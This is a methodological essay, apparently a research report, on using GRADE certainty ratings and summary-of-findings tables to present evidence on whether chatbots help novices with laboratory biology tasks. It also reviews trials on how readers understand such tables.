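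The rating would be the same for any minimal important difference below 50 per 1,000. It would change for someone interested only in effects as large as the forecasters expected, 150 more completions per 1,000. The whole interval is below that figure, so raters would have no reason to rate down for imprecision and could have high certainty that these chatbots made less difference to these novices than the forecasters expected. Active Site likewise concludes "with some confidence" that the effect was not large.

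For cell culture, the estimate is 136 more completions per 1,000, so the claim to rate is that chatbots produced an important gain. The interval, from 16 fewer to 342 more, includes differences too small to matter but no important loss, so the certainty falls one level to moderate.

This rating is a close call. When raters are unsure whether to go down one level or two, Guyatt and colleagues suggest asking whether the evidence better fits saying that the intervention "likely" has the effect or that it "may" have it. The chatbot group also finished cell culture sooner and with fewer attempts, which supports "likely". A rater more concerned that this outcome was one of four secondary outcomes could reasonably prefer "may" and rate the row low.

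The profile also needs a row for molecular cloning, in which participants joined pieces of DNA. Of the 77 people with chatbots, 12 completed it, compared with 14 of the 76 without. The difference is 28 fewer per 1,000, with an interval from 106 fewer to 126 more, so the certainty falls by two levels. A full table would also include the trial's other two secondary outcomes. The chatbot group had more completions in both, with 14 against 9 in virus production and 8 against 5 in RNA quantification, but these numbers are also small.

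### Indirectness

The people, chatbots and tasks in the trial are exactly the ones in the trial question, so indirectness isn't a problem there. It is a problem for the threat question, because nearly everything in that question differs from the trial.

| | In the trial | In the threat question | How the trial could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Paid volunteers, mostly undergraduates, working four hours a day for eight weeks | Someone set on causing harm, with no fixed hours | Unclear |
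| Chatbots | Mid-2025 models | Late-2026 models | Probably understates the help |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | Classifiers on, for many public models | Probably overstates the help |
| Tasks | Separate, harmless steps in a fully equipped laboratory | A whole project, including getting equipment and materials | Unclear |

Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, tell raters to judge how likely each mismatch is to change the effect substantially, because a mismatch alone isn't enough to lower the rating. In medicine, relative effects seldom differ much between groups of people, so the use of volunteers would be a weak reason to lower it. The tasks are a stronger reason because they stand in for the outcome that matters, and Guyatt and colleagues consider substitute outcomes the most worrying kind of mismatch. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World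 Risk*, also focuses on how far biosecurity tests are from an estimate of real-world risk.

The safeguards might make less difference than the table suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' study of computer-based biology tasks, about 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with potentially harmful uses, despite the safeguards. Developers may have strengthened their safeguards since then.

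*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) provides more evidence about the change in chatbots. It reports a reanalysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute. The researchers read the trial participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks, focusing on the cloning task. That task begins with choosing materials from a list, which needs no manual skill.

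In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the chatbot group who requested materials appeared to have chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, so only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

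The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). The higher figure is an upper limit because people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work. It also covers only the chatbot group, so it can't measure how much chatbots helped.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also handled poorly written prompts much less well. Better advice would remove one obstacle participants faced, so a new trial might find a larger gain. But this evidence is about the quality of advice, and no novice has yet used the better advice in a comparable trial, so it can't replace the effect in any row. It can help raters judge how out of date the trial is.

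*Core GRADE 5* describes a similar case from the covid-19 pandemic. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths. Laboratory tests later showed that the drugs were much less effective against new variants of the virus. There were no new trials, so a guideline panel treated the original ones as "very indirect" evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs. The laboratory results suggested that the benefit had mostly disappeared, whereas the chatbot transcripts suggest that the effect may have grown.

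The use of older chatbots and substitute tasks gives two strong reasons to rate certainty down two levels for the threat question. A rater who thought newer chatbots would make little difference might rate down only one level, which would leave certainty for cell culture at low.

### The finished evidence profile

This profile compares chatbots plus the internet with the internet alone, for adults with little or no laboratory experience. The letters refer to the notes below the profile.

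| Column of the profile | Core sequence of three tasks | Cell culture | Molecular cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies (design) | 1 (randomised trial) | 1 (randomised trial) | 1 (randomised trial) |
| Risk of bias | Not serious (a) | Not serious (a) | Not serious (a) |
| Inconsistency | One trial | One trial | One trial |
| Imprecision | Very serious, down 2 (b) | Serious, down 1 (c) | Very serious, down 2 (d) |
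| Publication bias | Undetected (e) | Undetected (e) | Undetected (e) |
| Completed with internet only (f) | 5 of 76 | 42 of 76 | 14 of 76 |
| Completed with chatbots | 4 of 77 | 53 of 77 | 12 of 77 |
| Risk ratio (95% interval) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Absolute effect per 1,000 (95% interval) | 14 fewer (50 fewer to 107 more) | 136 more (16 fewer to 342 more) | 28 fewer (106 fewer to 126 more) |
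| Indirectness, trial question | Not serious | Not serious | Not serious |
| **Certainty, trial question** | **Low** | **Moderate** | **Low** |
| Indirectness, threat question | Very serious, down 2 (g) | Very serious, down 2 (g) | Very serious, down 2 (g) |
| **Certainty, threat question** | **Very low** | **Very low** | **Very low** |

- (a) Participants knew their group, but the staff who tested their samples did not. The analysis counts 25 people with low attendance as not completing (12 with internet only, 13 with chatbots).
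- (b) Only 9 of 153 people completed the sequence. The interval includes both an important loss and an important gain, if the smallest difference that matters is 30 per 1,000.
- (c) The interval includes a large gain and differences too small to matter, but no important loss.
- (d) Only 26 people completed the task, and the interval includes both an important loss and an important gain.
- (e) An industry body paid for part of the trial, but the researchers registered it in advance.
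- (f) The baseline risk is the completion rate in the trial's internet group.
- (g) The trial tested mid-2025 chatbots, without safety classifiers, on harmless, separate tasks. A 2026 reanalysis suggests that newer chatbots give better advice, so the trial may understate their effect.

### How to write an explanatory note

Cochrane's *Guidance for better SoF Table explanations and judgments* recommends that notes be concise, informative and relevant, and gives acceptable and poor examples of each quality. It has separate examples for evidence profiles and Summary-of-Findings tables, because a note that suits a profile may be too detailed for a summary.

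Published notes are often uninformative. *Improving GRADE evidence tables part 2* surveyed the notes in 132 randomly selected Cochrane reviews and 10 guidelines. Among notes that explained a lower rating, 79% of those on indirectness were informative, but only 41% of those on imprecision. Authors also often omitted the source of the baseline risk, which note (f) gives in one sentence.

Compare two notes for the same cell, imprecision in the core sequence:

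- Poor: "Rated down for imprecision because of the small sample size and wide confidence interval."
- Good: "Only 9 of 153 people completed the sequence. The interval includes both an important loss and an important gain, if the smallest difference that matters is 30 per 1,000."

The poor note is true, but it would fit many other tables. It doesn't explain why the rating fell two levels rather than one, and it cites the sample size when the main problem was that so few people finished. The good note gives the number of completions and the threshold. A reader who thinks a difference matters only if it reaches 60 per 1,000 can see from the interval that the loss would no longer count as important, and could argue for a smaller downgrade.

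A note on indirectness should also state which way the mismatch probably shifts the result, if there is any evidence about this. The certainty rating can't show the direction, since it could be "very low" whether newer chatbots probably help more or less than the tested ones.

### Putting the ratings into plain language

GRADE has standard wording for each level of certainty, so readers don't have to remember what the levels mean. For moderate certainty, either "probably" or "likely" is fine if the report uses the same one throughout.

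| Certainty | If the estimate is an important gain | If the estimate is little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | Chatbots increase completion | Chatbots make little or no difference |
| Moderate | Chatbots probably increase completion | Chatbots probably make little or no difference |
| Low | Chatbots may increase completion | Chatbots may make little or no difference |
| Very low | We are very uncertain whether chatbots increase completion | We are very uncertain whether chatbots increase completion |

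The wording has to match both the certainty rating and the claim that was rated. Slightly fewer people completed the core sequence with chatbots, but the raters assessed a claim of little or no effect, so "Chatbots may reduce completion" would be wrong.

The summary-of-findings table for the trial question leaves out the separate judgements and adds these sentences. It covers adults with little or no laboratory experience, who had eight weeks to finish. The ratings are the illustrative ones from the profile.

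| Outcome | Internet only, per 1,000 | Chatbots and internet, per 1,000 (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Participants (trials) | Certainty of evidence | In plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 66 | 52 (16 to 173) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 153 (1) | Low: few completions | Chatbots may make little or no difference to how many novices complete the sequence |
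| Completed cell culture | 553 | 688 (537 to 895) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 153 (1) | Moderate: wide interval | Chatbots probably increase the number of novices who complete cell culture |
| Completed molecular cloning | 184 | 156 (78 to 310) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 153 (1) | Low: few completions | Chatbots may make little or no difference to how many novices complete cloning |

For the threat question, the numbers would stay the same, but every sentence would begin "We are very uncertain whether today's chatbots help a malicious novice". Readers could no longer tell from the wording that chatbots seemed to help with cell culture but not with the core sequence.

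### If almost every row is very low

One objection to using GRADE for AI risk is that the certainty column may be uninformative if nearly every row is rated "very low". Ratings could be this low because models change faster than researchers can run trials, and nobody can ethically test the worst outcomes. The review of AI routing had a similar problem, with every comparison of performance rated low or very low.

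Guyatt and colleagues argue that using very low certainty evidence is still better than deciding with no evidence. They note that guideline panels sometimes wrongly conclude that no evidence exists because they looked only for direct evidence. Leaving the Active Site trial out of a report because its chatbots were old would be the same mistake.

A stronger reply is that rows with the same rating can have different problems, and those problems show which study to run next.

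| Evidence, as an answer to the threat question | Main reasons for low certainty | Most useful next study |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | Few completions, old chatbots, substitute tasks | A much larger trial with current chatbots |
| Cell culture | Old chatbots, substitute task | A trial of similar size with current chatbots |
| Computer-based biology problems | Answers on a screen instead of laboratory work | A laboratory trial with the same chatbots |
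| Making a dangerous virus | No study, because it would be unsafe | Research on which harmless tasks best predict dangerous ones |

Repeating the trial with mid-2025 chatbots and more people would narrow the interval for the core sequence but would do little to answer the threat question. A trial with current chatbots would help more, but if it was no larger than the first one, the core-sequence row could stay just as imprecise. If 6.6% of novices complete the sequence without chatbots, researchers would need about 640 participants, more than four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A longer trial could also help by giving more people time to finish.

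The reply works only if readers can see the reasons, and GRADE's standard layout puts most of them in the evidence profile or the notes. A reader who sees only a column of "very low" ratings would be right to complain. Report authors can fix this by putting the main reason in the certainty cell, as in the summary table above. They can also include the narrower trial question, where the ratings differ.

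The objection is still partly right. For the threat question, the core sequence has enough problems to drop four levels, and cell culture has enough to drop three. Both are rated very low because the scale has no lower level. If most rows in a report have that rating, readers can't use the certainty column to rank them and have to rely on the written reasons.

### Low certainty doesn't mean low risk

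Readers may also take "low certainty" to mean that the danger is low, because AI developers use the same words to rate risk. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, rates the risk from misalignment as "low".

Readers used to medical tables could also misread a rating of very low certainty. Very low certainty that a drug works is often a reason not to take it. In a table about AI risk, however, the effect is usually a harm. Very low certainty that chatbots help attackers is no reason to remove the safeguards, because the true effect could be zero or much larger than the estimate.

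Specialists' writing about the Active Site trial suggests that the problem is real. Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" how often novices completed complex procedures, although the interval for the core sequence includes more than a doubling. The title of the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis asks why the chatbots didn't help, as if the trial had shown that they didn't. Rodriguez and colleagues report that some people took the results as confirmation that hands-on know-how is an important barrier. This evidence is only suggestive, because it concerns how specialists describe an uncertain result, and readers of a table might interpret such a result differently.

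GRADE's standard wording can add to the problem. "Chatbots may make little or no difference" is correct for the core sequence, but a worried official could find it more reassuring than the evidence justifies. Authors can prevent this by also stating what the study couldn't rule out.

| Wording that could suggest low risk | Wording that separates risk from certainty |
|---|---|
| Uplift from chatbots: low | Effect of chatbots: uncertain, and possibly large. Certainty of evidence: low |
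| Chatbots may make little or no difference | Chatbots may make little or no difference, but the trial could not rule out more than twice as many completions |
| There is no good evidence that today's chatbots help malicious novices | We don't know whether today's chatbots help malicious novices. The only laboratory evidence comes from older chatbots and harmless tasks |
| Very low | Very low certainty: older chatbots, harmless tasks |

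The column heading should be "Certainty of evidence", since "Certainty" alone could refer to how likely the harm is. If a report also rates the risk itself, that rating needs its own column and preferably a different scale, such as a probability range.

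## Do readers understand more with a table than without one

Readers find a number in a review faster and more accurately when the review includes a summary-of-findings table. The evidence on whether they understand the findings better is mixed, and no trial has shown that they make better decisions. The trials that compared a review with and without a table were all small and about medicine.

### Two trials by the table's designers

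The best-known evidence comes from the people who developed the table for Cochrane reviews. *Summary of Findings tables in Cochrane reviews improved understanding and rapid retrieval* (Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman, 2010) reports two trials that used a review of whether compression stockings prevent blood clots.

The first took place at a workshop for newcomers to evidence-based practice. Most participants were health professionals, and many didn't have English as their first language. The researchers randomly gave 47 people the review with the table and 25 the review without it, then asked how easy it was to use. With the table, 68% agreed they could easily find the results for important outcomes, compared with 40% without it.

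In the discussion afterwards, however, many people gave the wrong answer when asked to work out the risk with stockings. They were confused because the table gave the effect as a difference, "9 fewer per 1,000". The designers replaced that column with the risk in the stockings group and set up a second trial to test understanding directly.

All 33 people at a meeting of editorial, administrative, technical and marketing staff from Cochrane's groups in continental Europe took part. Fifteen received the review with the revised table and 18 received it without. The published abstract swaps these group sizes, but the percentages fit only the sizes given here (14 of 15 is 93%, and no whole number out of 18 gives 93%). *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* (Sharp, Awang Baki and colleagues, 2022) lists the results for all four questions.

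| Question | Correct without table | Correct with table | Minutes without table | Minutes with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a clot without stockings | 44% | 93% | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Risk of a clot with stockings | 11% | 87% | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| How confident the review's authors were | 67% | 87% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Which outcomes were important | 33% | 53% | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The differences on the two risk questions are too large to put down to chance, even with so few people. For the question about risk with stockings, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers is 0% to 26% without the table and 69% to 100% with it. The differences on the other two questions could easily be chance. This is disappointing because one of them, about the authors' confidence, was the question that tested whether readers notice the certainty column.

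The time saving reported in the abstract, from four minutes to 90 seconds, applies only to the question about the risk without stockings. The saving on the question about the risk with stockings could be due to chance, and people with the table were no faster on the other two questions. Participants also timed themselves.

The main weakness is that the table's designers also wrote the test. The answer to each risk question was a number with its own cell in the table, so the questions measured how well people could find a figure. Someone can copy "1 per 1,000" from a cell without being able to explain what it means for a passenger.

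The trial was also much smaller than planned. Rosenbaum and colleagues calculated that they needed 58 people per group but stopped at 33 in total, partly because the effect was already so large. Trials that stop early because of a large effect tend to overestimate it. The true gain in finding these numbers is probably still large, but 76 percentage points is unlikely to be an accurate estimate.

### A guideline workshop in Kenya

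Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues (2013) found no such gain in *Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development*. They tested three formats on a panel that was about to discuss national guidelines for newborn care. Seventy people attended the week-long workshop in Nairobi in 2010, nearly half of them paediatricians, and 65 completed the test.

Each panellist received evidence on three topics: feeding sick newborns, hand hygiene, and kangaroo care (holding a small baby skin to skin). Each topic came in a different, randomly assigned format: a systematic review alone, a review with summary-of-findings tables, or a layered report. The layered report had a short summary, then a brief narrative about the evidence and local conditions, then the full review.

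The panellists got their packs a month before the workshop. On its first day, they had up to 45 minutes to answer questions about the treatments' effects on death and illness, with the packs in front of them. They also rated how clear and accessible the evidence was.

| Format | Correct answers | Clarity score compared with review alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Review alone | 91 of 130 (70%) | |
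| Review with tables | 79 of 130 (61%) | 0.11 lower (0.71 lower to 0.48 higher) |
| Layered report | 80 of 129 (62%) | 0.52 higher (0.06 to 0.99 higher) |

People did slightly worse with the tables, though this could be chance. After adjusting for profession and topic, Opiyo and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 0.59 (interval 0.32 to 1.07). With a baseline of 700 correct answers per 1,000, that means 121 fewer (interval 273 fewer to 14 more). The tables could have made this panel's understanding considerably worse, but they are very unlikely to have improved it much.

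The panellists liked the narrative report best. 53% strongly preferred it to the full review, while 25% strongly preferred the review. 38% preferred the narrative to the summary-of-findings table, 23% preferred the table, and the rest were neutral. One panellist said in an interview that the table was good for rapid consultation but "doesn't give you a feel of how those conclusions were arrived at". Another had trouble telling the quality grades apart.

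It is less clear what readers thought of the tables compared with the reviews. Opiyo and colleagues write that 51% found the reviews easier to read than the tables, but their results table shows 51% finding the reviews harder. The comparison between the tables and the narrative also doesn't fully separate the two, because the layered report contained summary-of-findings tables too.

Poor preparation may explain part of the result. Six of the 65 panellists hadn't read the material, and 19 had never read a systematic review before. Only a quarter could calculate a risk ratio and only half could interpret one, so the table's risk ratios were probably not much help to the rest. The panellists also had less room to improve than participants in the Cochrane trial, since they got 70% of the answers right with the review alone.

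Both trials show that liking a format is a poor guide to understanding it. A trial that Sharp and colleagues describe found the same with an infographic. Patient representatives gave it a median of 33 out of 50 for reading experience, compared with 22.5 for a plain-language summary, but the median knowledge score was 7 out of 10 with either.

### The same facts in a table and in prose

Adding a table to a review also adds a summary, so these trials can't separate the effect of the layout from the effect of having a short version. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) showed 2,305 UK adults, matched to the census, either a simple table called a "fact box" or a short text with the same facts. The topic was either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccines for older adults.

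Participants could look at the information while they answered 12 questions about benefits and harms. They got 79.6% right with the table and 69.7% with the text, a difference of just over one question. The gain was similar at every level of education, and people who were bad with numbers seemed to benefit at least as much as others.

About six weeks later, 1,666 of them answered the same questions from memory. Those who had seen the table got 29.8% right and those who had seen the text got 27.7%, so both groups had forgotten most of it. When they saw the information again, those with the table scored 12 points higher.

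This is the strongest evidence that a table can help people understand numbers. Brick and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, and they wrote the comparison text to be clear and brief, which made it hard to improve on. One of the three authors works at the Harding Center for Risk Literacy, which publishes fact boxes, so this team wasn't entirely independent of its format either. A fact box is also simpler than a summary-of-findings table, and the questions weren't about how certain the evidence was.

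Some readers thought that "out of 100" or "out of 1,000" was the number of people studied. About 8% of the people who left comments wrote about sample size, and many of them made this mistake and complained that the research was too small. Readers could make the same mistake with any table that gives results "per 1,000". A separate column for the number of participants may not prevent it unless a note explains the difference.

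Smaller studies are less consistent. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a systematic review, covers three comparisons of tables with text. For ear infections, 85% of participants answered correctly with a table and 72% with text. The table made no clear difference for prostate cancer (61% with a table and 64% with text) or breast cancer (60% and 61%).

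### What the reviews of this research add

Three systematic reviews cover research on summary formats for professionals. All three include the Kenyan trial and two include the Rosenbaum trials, so the reviews are not independent.

Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, found six trials and concluded that summaries made little or no difference to understanding or to the use of evidence. But only two of the trials compared a summary with full reviews or a database of reviews. The other four compared different versions of a summary, so they can't show whether having a summary helps.

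Petkovic and colleagues also misread the Kenyan result. They took the odds ratios of 0.59 for tables and 0.66 for layered reports to mean more correct answers rather than fewer. In their discussion, they described a slight increase in understanding with both formats.

Sharp and colleagues reviewed formats for guideline groups and found five trials, three of which they counted as showing better knowledge or understanding. One of those three compared two table designs. The other two were Rosenbaum and colleagues' trials. Their workshop trial is doubtful evidence because it asked people whether the main findings were easy to understand, and 60% of those with the table agreed, compared with 56% of those without it. The review's only good evidence that adding a table improves understanding is therefore the trial with 33 Cochrane staff.

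*The effectiveness of interventions to disseminate the results* (South, Bailey and colleagues, 2024), the most recent of the three, found "no consistent benefits" across five studies of summary formats. South and colleagues also point out that participants in the Rosenbaum trials sat in the same room and could have seen each other's versions. This would probably have made the difference look smaller, so it can't explain the large effect.

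Newer studies haven't settled the question. In *Co-design workshops to develop evidence synthesis summary formats*, Murray, Magendran and colleagues (2024) worked on new formats with Irish guideline groups. In *Comparative Analysis of Expert, Clinician, and Health Care User Interactions*, Vitlov, Bralić and colleagues (2026) tracked 120 people as they used tables. Neither study compared readers with and without a table.

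The evidence on whether adding a table to a review improves understanding consists of two small trials with conflicting results. A GRADE rater would start at high certainty and could lower it one level for inconsistency and another for imprecision, to low. For officials reading about AI, the rater would probably lower it again for indirectness, to very low.

### Whether decisions improve

None of the trials above observed readers making a real decision. Brick and colleagues came closest, by asking people whether they would recommend the treatment to a relative. Of the people given the table, 63% said yes, compared with 61% of those given the text, so better understanding hardly changed the choice. This doesn't mean the table failed. There was no correct choice, since both treatments had benefits and harms that people could reasonably disagree about.

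Petkovic and colleagues include one trial that tried to measure what organisations did. Some Canadian public health departments received emails about seven reviews on children's weight, with links to summaries and full texts. After 18 months, their staff did not report using evidence in decisions more than staff who only had access to a database of reviews, but their departments had adopted more policies and programmes backed by evidence. The trial can't show how much the summaries contributed, because the emails also drew attention to the research.

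South and colleagues found that none of the studies of summary formats had measured a change in policy or practice. They found better evidence for sending trained educators to talk to health professionals in person, which probably changes practice, especially prescribing. An AI institute with a limited budget might do more good by briefing officials in person than by perfecting its tables, though nobody has compared the two.

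The most encouraging result for tables comes from an experiment with hypothetical budgets in the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*. The experiment surveyed 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies on the most they would pay for government programmes that differed in how many people they reached, what they achieved and how long the effects lasted. When a programme's impact doubled, their valuation rose by only 33%, but it rose by about 59% when they saw two programmes side by side.

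Toma and Bell's own paper on the experiment, *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2022), reports that members of the public were even less responsive, with a rise of 21% for a doubling of impact. Tables are good at showing options side by side, but the researchers tested a display of two programmes, whereas a summary-of-findings table compares one intervention with its alternative.

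Researchers with access to officials can measure real decisions. In *How Research Affects Policy*, researchers told some Brazilian mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap and effective policy. This increased by 10 percentage points the probability that a mayor's government would adopt the letters. The experiment compared mayors who heard about the research with mayors who didn't, so it provides no evidence on formats. A similar trial could give some officials an AI risk report with tables and others the same report without them, then record what each group asks developers to do.

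### The readers most like officials

The Cochrane staff, who showed the largest gain, are the least like officials reading an AI risk report. They worked with systematic reviews for a living and had a few specific figures to find. The Kenyan panel, the group that did no better with tables, is a much closer match. Its members had different kinds of expertise, little time, a thick pack of documents and a national policy to discuss at the end.

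Opiyo and colleagues reported a separate result for the policymakers on the panel, who seemed to do better with tables. The odds ratio was 1.5, but its interval runs from 0.15 to 15.15, so tables could have helped them a lot, hindered them a lot or made no difference.

Officials also differ in which briefs they would use. In a US trial that Petkovic and colleagues describe, state legislators said they were more likely to use a brief built around statewide data (an average rating of 4.1 out of 5) than one built around a personal story (3.1). Their staff said they were more likely to use the story brief (3.4) than the data brief (2.5). A table might therefore suit a minister better than the adviser who reads the report first, or the reverse.

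*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) studied the people whose work most resembles that of AI officials. In November 2025, 1,713 US local government employees looked at tables that each described two made-up programmes in housing, criminal justice or employee wellbeing. The tables had 15 lines, including effect size, evaluation method, sample size and cost. The researchers varied these at random and asked the employees which programme, if either, they would recommend.

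| Change in the table | Increase in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 percentage points |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | 8.9 |
| Statistically significant result instead of a non-significant one | 4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 (could be chance) |

The employees largely ignored the information that would have let them tell strong evidence from weak. They even rated the research behind programmes with large effects as more trustworthy, although the size of the effect was unrelated to the quality of the study. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. The employees were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the effect as a percentage change instead of a difference in percentage points.

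These results may not apply to all officials. Only 0.7% of the people invited took part, few of them were elected, and nothing depended on their answers. The Brazilian mayors, by contrast, put more value on larger studies. Spohn and colleagues also didn't compare the tables with prose, so the employees might have ignored weak evidence in any format.

Still, the halo effect is a serious problem for a table about AI risk. Suppose one row reports, with very low certainty, that a chatbot triples the success rate on a dangerous task, and another reports a small effect with high certainty. Officials like these would probably remember the tripling and assume that the research behind it was good. A single certainty rating might be harder to overlook than separate lines on method and sample size, but Spohn and colleagues didn't include one in their tables.

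## Which table designs readers handle best

A table's design can greatly affect how many readers answer questions about it correctly. In one trial, a new layout raised the share of correct answers by more than 60 percentage points on two questions and made no clear difference on others. All the tables in these studies were medical, and most of the readers worked in health care or research. Officials reading about AI would probably make the same kinds of mistakes, but perhaps more or less often.

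### What went wrong with the first drafts

In *User Testing and Stakeholder Feedback*, Rosenbaum, Glenton and colleagues (2010) tested drafts of Cochrane's first table on 21 health professionals and researchers in Norway and the UK. Each person thought aloud while working through a draft. The team had planned to ask whether the table was useful and easy to use, and hadn't expected professionals to have trouble understanding it.

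Readers mainly struggled to work out what each number referred to. One column gave the treatment's effect as "9 fewer per 1000". Five of the 13 people in the first round took this to mean "9" or "9 or fewer". Some made the mistake even after reading the phrase aloud correctly. Rosenbaum (2010), in *Improving the User Experience of Evidence*, explains that the cells in a row counted different things, so readers had to switch from a number of people to a difference between two numbers. People who misread a cell usually don't notice, so asking them whether they understood the table won't reveal the problem.

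Empty cells, abbreviations such as "RR" and "CI", and results on unfamiliar scales also confused readers. Readers had no serious trouble with the certainty ratings, although most had never heard of GRADE. But 18 of the 21 said the ratings affected how credible they found the table. In separate tests of short summaries for health policymakers, some participants began to doubt the information when they saw a "low quality" rating. AI risk tables will contain many low ratings, so they should include a note that a low rating describes the studies and doesn't mean the table was carelessly made.

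The designers also had to satisfy an advisory group of more than 50 people from across Cochrane, including statisticians, editors and review authors. The group mostly wanted precision, but drafts precise enough for them were too complicated for the test readers. When the designers proposed replacing "9 fewer per 1000" with the risk in the treated group, several advisers objected that the difference was more precise and easier to present. Rosenbaum believes they would have rejected the change without the test results.

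The designers then tried to keep the same kind of number across each row, and added labels such as "studies" next to figures that could be misread. They based these fixes on their own small tests, and the later trials tested the whole table rather than each fix. Cochrane's website could not reproduce the final design exactly, so its readers saw a slightly different version from the one tested.

Rows in a table about AI may count different things, such as novices, answers or test runs, so each cell should state its unit.

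### A trial of a new format

Some review authors and editors still wanted the difference between the two risks. Carrasco-Labra, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *Improving GRADE evidence tables part 1*, tested a format that brought it back. They randomly assigned 290 clinicians, guideline developers and researchers to see either the standard table or the new one. Both contained results from the same review of probiotics for children on antibiotics. The new table differed in several ways:

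- It had a column for the difference between the two risks, such as "13.4% fewer children".
- A column headed "What happens" gave the effect and its certainty in a sentence, in place of a column for comments.
- The main reason for a lower rating was beside the rating as well as in the notes.
- Risks were percentages instead of numbers per 1,000.
- The numbers of participants and studies were under the name of the outcome instead of in their own column.
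- The notes had the heading "Explanations" instead of "Footnotes", and the definitions of the four certainty levels were gone.

Despite the additions, the new table was no wider. Each version had seven columns.

Participants answered seven multiple-choice questions with the table in front of them. The trial's main aim was to show that the new format was no more than 10 percentage points worse on any question, and it showed this for all seven.

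| Question | Correct with standard table | Correct with new table | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many fewer children under five will have diarrhoea with probiotics? | 35% | 98% | 63 (55 to 71) |
| Which statement best represents the results on adverse events? | 26% | 88% | 62 (52 to 71) |
| Which result for children under five is most certain? | 90% | 97% | 7 (0 to 12) |
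| How many fewer or more children over five will have diarrhoea with probiotics? | 88% | 94% | 6 (0 to 13) |
| Why is the evidence on adverse events rated low? | 82% | 89% | 7 (−2 to 15) |
| Will fewer children under five have diarrhoea with probiotics? | 96% | 96% | 0 (−5 to 5) |
| How many participants and studies are there for adverse events? | 98% | 95% | −3 (−8 to 2) |

Carrasco-Labra and colleagues classify the last three results as similar across formats and the two above them as small differences in favour of the new format. After correcting for the number of questions, only the two large differences are clearly greater than chance would explain.

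A missing column can't fully explain the first of these results. Readers of the standard table had to subtract one risk from another to answer both questions, but only 35% got the question about children under five right, compared with 88% for children over five. The wording or answer options of the under-five question may have misled people, for example if one option was the risk with probiotics rather than the difference.

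The second large gain probably came from the "What happens" column. In the new table, the entry for adverse events stated that there may be little or no difference. In the standard table, the comments cell only listed the side effects, so readers had to combine the numbers with the rating and know how GRADE would word the result. The question showed that people could find and use the new table's sentence, but not that they could explain why the evidence supported it.

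The groups were also uneven, with 122 people getting the new table and 168 the standard one, although the software should have divided them equally. Random assignment with equal odds would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. If 46 people had dropped out of the new-table group unrecorded, and all of them would have answered wrongly, the new table's scores on the top two questions would fall to about 71% and 64%. Those scores would still be far above the standard table's 35% and 26%, but the small differences on other questions would disappear.

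#### Percentages or numbers per 1,000

Carrasco-Labra and colleagues suggest that percentages may be better than numbers per 1,000. Their trial can't show this, because the new table also changed the layout. They also cite a large trial in which US adults understood percentages better. But the protocol for their own trial, *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format* (Carrasco-Labra, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues, 2015), describes an earlier systematic review in which people understood "15 out of 100" better than "15%".

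Percentages can be misread in the difference column. "13.4% fewer children" could be taken to mean that the number of children with diarrhoea fell by 13.4%, when it fell by 60%, from 22.3% to 8.9%. "134 fewer per 1,000 children" avoids this confusion. Numbers per 1,000 or per 100,000 also suit rare outcomes, including many in AI risk, for which percentages would be tiny decimals.

#### What readers said they wanted

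Readers mostly liked the additions. The difference column and the "What happens" column were each supported by 88%, and 86% preferred to have the reasons beside the rating. Some found the heading "What happens" unclear, so "In plain language" may be better. The table omitted the definitions of the certainty levels, which 72% wanted included. Readers of an AI report are even less likely to know these definitions, and a line under the table can easily supply them.

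### A second trial with smaller differences

*Improving grading of recommendations assessment, development, and evaluation evidence tables part 4* (Morgan, Yepes-Nuñez and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard GRADE table, an alternative GRADE table, and a table adapted from those used by the Evidence-based Practice Center program, which produces reviews for the US government. The trial randomised 179 users of systematic reviews, including policymakers, and 129 finished.

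Fewer than 35% of readers given the adapted US table could correctly state a risk or the difference between two risks, compared with more than 85% of those given either GRADE table. All of the readers were used to reading reviews, so their experience did not make up for a poor layout.

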